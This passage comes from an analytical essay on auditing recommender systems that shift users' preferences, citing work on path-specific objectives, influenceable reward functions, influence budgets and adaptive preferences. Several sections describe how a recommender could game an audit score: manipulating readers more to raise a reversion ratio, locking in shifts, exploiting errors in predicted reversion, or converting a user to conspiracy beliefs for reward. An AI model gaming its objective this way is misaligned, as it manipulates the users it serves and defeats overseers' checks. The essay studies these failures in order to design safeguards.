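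| C | 12 | 4 | 0.67 |

Feed A has the best reversion ratio even though it caused the largest shift and may have influenced its readers for a year, while Feed B has the worst ratio even though it barely changed anyone. The ratio also depends on how the auditor restored the options and how long she waited, neither of which affects how far preferences had shifted before the restoration.

A company therefore cannot replace D in the 2022 formula with a reversion ratio. It could use the ratio to better forecast how long shifts last, and then decide how much to penalize the lasting ones.

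### Training a system on reversion

Suppose a company takes reversion as a sign that missing options caused a shift in preferences, and lowers the recommender's score when readers revert. The recommender can raise its score by removing fewer options, as the company hopes, or by making the shift harder to undo. For example, it could build a strong routine around domestic news, or prompt readers to follow accounts that will keep shaping their feeds, as happened on X. The company would then mistake a preference that never reverts for learning.

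Rewarding reversion creates a different problem, because a recommender can improve its score by manipulating its readers more. If the recommender behind feed C adds a temporary shift of 10 points that disappears completely, its total shift rises to 22 points, the lasting shift stays at 4, and the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82.

The recommender also keeps ranking stories after restoration. It could raise the ratio by pushing foreign news at the reader until she chose it, and the score would count this second induced shift as recovery. If she had learned to care about housing policy, her lasting interest would lower the ratio, so the recommender would score higher if she forgot what she had learned. This could happen without any designer intending it, because training favours whatever behaviour raises the score.

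Reversion also takes too long to measure to be an ordinary training signal. Each measurement takes months and may need thousands of people per arm, while training adjusts a recommender many times. The company would have to train on predicted reversion, and the recommender might then learn to exploit errors in the predictions. That did not visibly happen in the 2022 simulation, where the network estimated a sum of 15.15 for the penalized recommender it had helped to train and the true sum was 15.52. But that network did not have to predict how people respond when a lost option returns.

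### Three ways to use the results

One remedy is to penalize the shift and its persistence separately:

engagement − a·D₁ − b·D₂

Here D₁ and D₂ are the gaps before and after restoration, and the weights a and b express how much the company cares about each. If both weights are 1, the recommender with gaps of 12 and 4 loses 16 points and the one that added a temporary shift loses 26, so adding the shift no longer benefits the recommender. The formula still penalizes preference changes that come from learning. A company could reduce the penalty when readers pass a knowledge test, but the recommender might then teach them just enough to pass.

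A second remedy is to keep participants' audit data out of training. The platform's recommender apparently learned from the sleep campaign, which shows why this is necessary. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such interventions deliberately to discover hidden preferences and match content to users better. An audit would produce the same kind of commercially useful information about who returns to foreign news.

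The recommender still has to respond to each participant's clicks, or the audit would be testing an artificial product. The company could update each participant's own profile as usual but exclude their data from the model it trains on all users. The recommender should also be unable to detect who is in the audit, since it could otherwise behave differently toward them.

The third remedy is to use audits only to decide whether to release a system. The recommender then never trains on the result, which removes most of the incentives described above. Some pressure remains because the company can keep submitting new versions until one passes. If each of 20 unacceptable versions has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A company should therefore set the passing standard in advance, recruit new participants for each attempt and publish the failures.

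Combining the second and third remedies is the safest way to use an audit for now. Designers could still penalize preference change during training, using a model of preferences that they correct with earlier audits. They should then base the release decision on a separate audit with people who weren't in the earlier ones.

### Removing the incentive to change preferences

Penalties leave a recommender with some incentive to change preferences. In the 2022 objective, a third of the score still comes from engagement under the user's current preferences, so a recommender can gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that incentive. They treat preferences as "delicate" state, meaning a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to define a good reward for.

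A recommendation can earn a click because the user likes the item, or because earlier recommendations changed what she likes. The method excludes the second causal path from action to reward by calculating the reward as if her preferences had developed under some default behaviour. The designers can freeze her preferences, simulate a default recommender, or assume a rule for natural change. The recommender then gets no credit for changing her preferences.

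In a small example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person falls in for some other reason.

By analogy, a recommender trained this way would not hide foreign stories to make the news reader more predictable. If she lost interest in them for another reason, it would serve her domestic news and might narrow her feed further.

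Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users with ten types of article. It slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and the three defaults gave similar results. Preferences still drifted even when recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The random-recommender baseline can therefore influence preferences too. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive guarantees safety only if the preferences are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

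They compared their method with context-swapping, which regularly moves a recommender to a different population of users so that it benefits less from the changes it causes. Context-swapping reduced drift at first, but later it made the recommender more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

An option-restoration audit could test whether users' preferences are stable in the required sense. It measures the whole effect of a feed, including side effects that the recommender had no incentive to produce. It cannot measure the path-specific effect directly, because experiments alone can identify that effect only over a single step. A large preference shift in an audit would therefore not prove that the recommender had an incentive to manipulate anyone.

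### When the objective itself can change

The choice of baseline becomes harder in Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model lets a person's reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she values them, change over time and in response to the AI. It defines influence as any difference from how the reward function would have evolved had the AI done nothing. The paper compares eight objectives, including these five:

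| What the AI maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Reward by the person's preferences at each moment | Changing her preferences often pays |
| Reward by her initial preferences | Can lock them in, or even push her away from them |
| Reward by the preferences she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on natural change |
| Reward at each moment, provided her preferences evolve as they would without the AI | May permit little except doing nothing |
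| An outcome that every possible set of her preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | May permit nothing except doing nothing |

In one example, an AI can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximizes his total reward, with each step judged by his preferences at the time, will always convert him. An AI that judges every step by his initial preferences won't convert him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it will keep him one and draw him back if he changes his mind.

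An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. A penalty that uses initial preferences as its baseline can therefore fail to discourage influence.

Making an AI plan less far ahead is not enough either. It can rule out slow manipulation, but it also leaves delayed harms out of the AI's planning. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks now but loses users' trust later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

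The last objective in the table could still be useful in some audits. Suppose a reader who loves foreign news rates a mixed feed 2 points better than no app and a domestic-only feed 1 point worse. A reader who has come to prefer domestic news rates the mixed feed 1 point better than no app and the domestic-only feed 3 points better. Only the mixed feed passes, because both readers prefer it to no app. The exposed and unexposed arms of an audit would contain people with each kind of preference, so the auditor could ask both groups to compare each feed with no app. If the groups disagreed about every feed, none would pass, and the objective would favor having no app.

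*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of personalized AI, takes the opposite approach to the initial-preference baseline. Its simulated users change their preferences after life events, and it counts reliance on an outdated preference as an error. That is reasonable when someone's circumstances have changed, but an assistant that learned only to keep up with current preferences would also follow a shift it had caused.

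### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) replace the penalty with limits. An AI may pursue a person's estimated well-being only in ways that satisfy several constraints, one of which is bounded influence. At each time t, the gap is

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

θₜ is the person's preferences, π is the AI's way of acting, and π₀ is a baseline. E gives the expected preferences under π and π₀, and d measures the distance between them. The sum of these distances must stay within a budget B, and no single distance may exceed δ.

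Unlike a reversion ratio, the budget counts every month that a shift lasts. In the earlier example, two gaps started at 12 points. One shrank by a third each month, and the other levelled off at 4 points. Over the first 12 monthly measurements, starting at restoration, the first gap adds up to about 36 and the second to about 64. The second total keeps growing by about 4 points a month.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they have moved from the baseline. If δ is 5, the rule would allow a 4-point jump overnight, but a shift of half a point a month would break it in the eleventh month. To control speed, the rule would have to limit how much the gap from the baseline grows each month. Comparing expected preferences can also hide changes that cancel out. If a feed were equally likely to push a reader 10 points toward foreign news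 or 10 points away from it, the gap would be zero.

Two of the other constraints could make the budget less likely to penalize learning. One forbids an AI from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, so an auditor could distinguish a shift that followed accurate reporting from one that followed false claims. The other requires the AI to preserve a person's future options when it is uncertain what she wants. For the news reader, the AI would keep showing some foreign stories after she had skipped a few.

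The paper leaves the choice of distance measure, limits and baseline to others, and it contains no experiment. It acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. Audits could supply realistic figures for B and δ by measuring how large ordinary preference shifts are and how long they last.

### Tests on real users

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a recommender trained to avoid shifting real users' preferences. The closest is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues compared how different rankings affected people's attitudes. But they chose the rankings for the kinds of content each promoted, and none of the rankings predicted or penalized preference shifts.

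The trial does show that outsiders could run such a test. Its browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that each platform sent, then reordered, removed or added posts before the user saw them. It recorded 196 million items and 84 million actions such as likes and shares, the kind of data the 2022 method needs. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. We can't tell from these small changes how a preference penalty would affect use, but they suggest that a platform can change its ranking for social reasons without losing much use.

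In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to an ordinary engagement ranking, a penalized one or an intact feed. After several months, they would restore the missing options for half the people in each of the first two groups. They would use the same test pairs throughout and compare the results with the shifts their model predicted.

This test would have to be larger than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had about 1,400 people for each new ranking. Without a baseline adjustment, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. Showing that the penalty had halved a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take about 4,360 people per group, by the earlier power calculation. Finding out whether the remaining shift was easier or harder to reverse would take more people.

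## Whether the earlier or the later preference should count

Even after a trial large enough to measure those shifts, the company would still have to decide which preference should count. If readers' taste for domestic politics had depended on the other stories being missing, that would not make it a mistake, because many good preferences depend on circumstances. Someone who moves north may come to love skating, then lose interest after moving south again, without having been wrong to skate. The earlier preference shouldn't count more just because it came first, since the feed may have shaped that one too.

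Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adaptive preferences, and some think there is often nothing wrong with them. Their answers lead to different advice about what the app should show her.

### Causes that have to stay hidden

The case against the later preference is strongest if the reader never made up her own mind. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge, if she reflected, that what she pursues is valuable, and her reflection must be independent. An influence is covert if it could explain the preference only if it stayed hidden from the person, and covert influence destroys that independence.

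Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and at the interval people want ice cream. They think they want it because it is good. Once they learn about the advertisements, they have to either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

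The news reader is less clearly like the filmgoers. She didn't know that the app had dropped foreign stories, but Colburn distinguishes an explanation that hasn't occurred to someone from one that couldn't. If she finds out and says that she must have got used to domestic news and still likes it, the explanation still holds now that she knows it, so the influence was not covert. If she had been telling herself that foreign reporting is shallow, and the discovery makes this look like an excuse, the influence probably was covert. After the final measurement, an auditor could check by telling readers what the app had done and then repeating the test pairs. Restoration can't replace this step, because a reader may return to foreign stories without learning why they vanished.

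Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument confuses what causes a preference with what justifies it, and so does not show anything wrong with preferences formed this way. The advertisements may have caused a filmgoer's desire, but the taste of ice cream could still justify it. Bruckner also distinguishes how a preference began from why a person keeps it. In earlier work, which Breakey draws on, Bruckner proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. In the 2011 reply, Bruckner adds that the person should examine how the preference formed as well as what it is for. The news reader would therefore have to know about the missing year before her endorsement counted for much.

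The two positions are closer than they appear. Bruckner discusses a further condition, that the person would repudiate the preference, and sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to it. If that condition is added, both positions imply that the auditor should tell the reader what happened and ask whether she stands by her preference.

They could still disagree about a reader whose standards have changed along with her tastes. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also doesn't want to have such disobedient desires. Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she acts on her reluctance and revises her ideal of obedience. Colburn adds that the ideal could be an adaptation to a society that offers little to independent-minded women, in which case her endorsement of a preference would be no more independent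 than the preference itself.

### Whether adaptation is the real problem

As Eftekhari (2020) explains in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that this debate focuses on the wrong feature, because if an adaptive preference is troubling, something other than the adaptation makes it so. Two invented readers show the view's appeal. One loses access to foreign news, becomes absorbed in council meetings, and makes friends there. The other has a full feed and spends eight hours a day on celebrity gossip that leaves her miserable. The second seems to need more help, even though only the first has adapted.

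Eftekhari replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive mistake in reasoning. A car buyer with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, then finds that she can't get the efficient car. She can sensibly buy the elegant one instead. But she has no reason to decide that fuel efficiency matters less, because her commute is still as long.

The news reader could make the same mistake. Suppose she used to follow foreign elections because her employer exports to those countries. If she still has the job a year later but now considers those elections unimportant, their absence from her feed has changed her judgement of their importance without giving her a reason to change it. An auditor could ask readers to rank their reasons for following the news before and after the year of narrowed news. Some people's rankings change anyway, and the unexposed arm would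 show how many.

Even if Dorsey is right about the reader, adaptation weakens the company's defence of its feed. Her taste for domestic news may be harmless, or even good for her, but it is weak evidence of whether the company was right to remove the foreign stories.

### Giving up what one cannot have

Breakey defends some adaptation as wise. "Hellenistic Adaptation", named after an insight that the Stoics and Epicureans shared, means losing a desire because it is unlikely to be satisfied or too burdensome to pursue. Someone who keeps wanting the unattainable risks disappointment and uses up effort she needs for her other desires. Anyone who can grant or refuse what she wants also has power over her. Unlike the fox, who decides the grapes are sour, a person who adapts this way concludes only that wanting the thing was doing her no good.

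A preference can also deserve respect even if it came from mistreatment. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her.

Breakey's defence of giving things up doesn't fit the news reader very well. It requires some awareness of pursuing a thing without success, and she never noticed that the stories had gone. Foreign news also wasn't out of reach in the way that flying is for a child who wishes she could fly, since the company could have restored it. Breakey argues that political institutions should let people form accurate, stable expectations, because people fit their desires to what they expect. Readers can't form such expectations if an app changes its selection without telling them. If the app had announced the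 end of its foreign coverage and she had decided to stop minding, the defence would apply to her.

Even then, it would cover only her own feed. Breakey thinks an adaptive preference gives someone good reasons to consent to or refuse what happens to her, but not to decide what opportunities other people get. A recommender can easily let one person's adaptive preference affect those opportunities. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, explains that most social media recommenders predict a user's response from how similar users responded to similar posts. A new subscriber who resembles the news reader could therefore see little foreign news because of an adaptation she never made.

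### Whether either preference tracks welfare

Choosing between the earlier and later preferences assumes that at least one of them is worth satisfying. Khosrowi and Beck question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. They argue that the field relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural research and philosophy have contradicted. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) similarly observes that the dominant evaluation measures, such as click-through rates, treat behaviour as the truth about satisfaction, although clicks can't reveal, for example, how confident a person feels in her decision.

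In Brown's example, someone scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it, thought it a waste of time, or watched it because she hated it, or she may not have watched it at all because her spouse was talking to her. The recommender records the same twelve seconds in each case. If the news reader's old clicks on foreign news were mostly hate-watching, a reversion ratio of 1 could mean that the audit had revived a habit she was better off without. Even an audit's fixed test pairs don't show whether she is glad to want what she picks.

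Brown's account of authenticity includes volitional alignment, which means acting on desires that one also wants to have. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and longs to paint lacks this alignment, even if she practises law diligently. By this standard, neither the reader's earlier preference nor her later one has an initial advantage, and the one she endorses has the stronger claim.

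A recommender can also improve a person's self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". An auditor who treated her earlier interests as the authentic ones and tried to restore them would be trying to undo what she had learned about herself.

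Feeds can also give people false ideas about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But she sees the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a London neighbourhood with a large Muslim population. After a year of domestic stories, the news reader may likewise have concluded that she doesn't care about the wider world. The auditor should tell her that foreign stories vanished and why. If they vanished because she skipped a few articles in a busy week, her feed was poor evidence of who she is.

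### Asking people how they want to change

If what matters is the preference a person stands behind, the obvious step is to ask her. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, distinguish several attitudes that a recommender could ask about:

| Attitude | What it concerns | Example for the news reader |
|---|---|---|
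| Meta-preference | A preference she has now | She enjoys political gossip and wishes she didn't |
| Conative preference | What she will prefer in future | She wants to become curious about foreign news again |
| Preference-change preference | How her preferences change | She welcomes a persuasive documentary but objects to a secret ranking rule |

A recommender that could foresee a shift in a user's preferences would ask for consent before causing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. Ashton and Franklin find it unsatisfactory to penalize recommenders for changing preferences, because people want some of those changes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a recommender that protected every existing taste would not help with that.

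Asking users what they want also has problems. Brown notes that many users see little value in the controls that platforms already offer. More control could also have prevented House's discovery, since she probably would not have requested sapphic playlists. Brown proposes showing people the pattern when asking, for example by telling a user that she often engages with content popular among a certain group and asking if she would like more.

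Ashton and Franklin acknowledge the harder problem that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and then get their consent to everything else. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

An option-restoration audit could help to find out. Before restoration, the auditor would ask readers in each arm whether they want to remain interested in foreign news. Here are two invented outcomes:

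| Outcome | Unexposed readers who say yes | Exposed readers who say yes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feed changed choices only | 70% | 69% |
| Feed changed choices and meta-preferences | 70% | 45% |

In the first outcome, the narrowed feed changed what readers chose but apparently not what they wanted to care about, provided the study was large enough to rule out a difference that mattered. The auditor can then use the readers' answers to help judge the shift. In the second outcome, the feed also changed the standard by which readers would judge the shift.

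Restoring headlines may not reverse that deeper change, because the readers may also have lost what made foreign news seem worth following, such as conversations with friends who follow it or essays on why a distant war affects them. The auditor could restore these for a random half of the exposed readers and ask again. If the figure returned to about 70%, that would suggest the lower figure had depended on the absence of such conversations and essays. If it stayed at 45%, the auditor would still find it hard to tell learning from habit or lasting adaptation.

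A sceptic could then ask whether the feed had shaped readers' views about their meta-preferences, and repeat the question at every higher level. In an audit, this regress may be short, partly because few people have settled views about their meta-preferences. The auditor also wants to know only what one system did, and doesn't need to find preferences that nothing has ever influenced. Once the exposed and unexposed arms closely agree at some level, the auditor has no evidence that the feed distorted readers' judgement there, and little reason to go higher.

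That agreement wouldn't prove the judgement sound, because something else could have distorted both arms' judgements in the same way. The woman in Friedman's example has no comparison group that grew up outside her society, and people who have used the same app since childhood may have none either. If the arms still disagree at the highest level where people can give sensible answers, restoring more options may not settle whose standard should count.

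### When someone has simply changed

More information may not settle which preference should count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that an AI can sometimes aim at what a person would want if she knew more or thought harder. But people also change through drift, by choice, or through transformative experiences, and their new preferences are then no more informed or rational than the old ones. Preferences that adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment raise the same difficulty.

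One response is to count a person's past, present and future selves separately and weigh what each wants. Suppose the reader's earlier self values a full feed at 8 and a domestic one at 3, while her later self values them at 4 and 6. If the earlier self has weight w, the totals are

full feed: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

domestic feed: 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w

The full feed scores higher whenever w is above 2/7 (about 0.29). An audit might provide rough values for the four ratings, if the two selves' scales can be compared at all, but no experiment can determine w. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this approach ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person.

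One proposal is to hold AI systems to standards suited to their social roles, which the people with a stake in them would negotiate. A standard for news apps might require them to tell readers when they drop a subject and offer an easy way to restore it. An app could follow that rule without deciding whether a reader's earlier or later preference counts. But the rule would not determine what the app should show by default to someone whose taste has already changed, and the negotiators might disagree about that as much as philosophers do.

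### Four possible results

The auditor has restored the foreign stories, explained why they disappeared, and asked the reader how she feels about her present preference. Her answer matters whether or not she has reverted to her earlier preference.

| Result | Response with the broadest support | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| She reverts and is glad | Keep the foreign stories | Very little |
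| She reverts and regrets it | Help her limit what she regrets | Whether choices or regret should set the default |
| She does not revert and can give reasons | Serve domestic news, with foreign news within reach | Whether her reasons explain her preference |
| She does not revert and cannot give reasons | Do the same, and ask again later | Whether a preference needs reasons |

If she reverts and is glad, the restored preference meets Bruckner's test and has Brown's volitional alignment. On Breakey's argument, she has no reason to suppress a desire that she can now easily satisfy. Someone who shares Dorsey's view would ask whether foreign news is good for her, and her gladness is some evidence that it is. But several weeks of restored stories may have produced the gladness as well as the preference. To check this, the auditor could ask the unexposed readers how they feel about their own interest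 in foreign news and compare their answers with hers.

The views differ more sharply if the reader is watching war footage at midnight again and wishes she weren't. Bruckner's test would favour the quieter taste she had while the footage was missing, even though the app gave it to her without asking, if she endorses that taste knowing how it arose. Colburn would see no covert influence if she now decided to mute the footage, because she would be shaping her own habits deliberately. Breakey could also support that decision, since the desire to watch does her more harm than good.

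Until she decides, the app needs a default. A company that goes by what she chooses would keep showing the footage, and one that goes by what she endorses would hold it back. Keeping it one tap away isn't neutral for someone who struggles to resist it. Her regret may also come from the year when her options were narrowed. If unexposed readers watch just as much footage and sleep just as badly without regretting it, the auditor should ask why she does, which may simply be because she learned what a good night's sleep is like.

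A reader who stays with domestic news and can say why is an easier case. She may explain that housing law affects people she knows and that committees decide most of it. Bruckner would accept her preference if she endorses it knowing that foreign stories were missing for a year. Colburn would ask whether her reasons really explain the preference. Eftekhari's account suggests checking whether she came to care more about housing because she learned about it, or less about foreign affairs only because they were missing. Either doubt would justify offering her more foreign stories to sample, but would hardly justify overriding her choice.

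The reader who can't explain her preference may not have thought it through, and Colburn's conditions don't require her to. For example, a talented geneticist and pianist can endorse curing cancer by devoting herself to it, without ever consciously weighing it against a concert career. Many people can't explain their taste in music either, and Amy's love of tennis would deserve respect even if she couldn't explain it.

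But a reader who shrugs may be resigned rather than content. Breakey describes learned helplessness, in which people keep a desire but stop treating it as a reason for anyone to act. A reader who says she would like to know what is happening abroad, but that there is no point in asking, still wants foreign news. She needs to see the app respond when she asks for it. If a reader is content, the app can keep serving the domestic stories she chooses, while the company avoids using her adapted choices to decide what new subscribers see.
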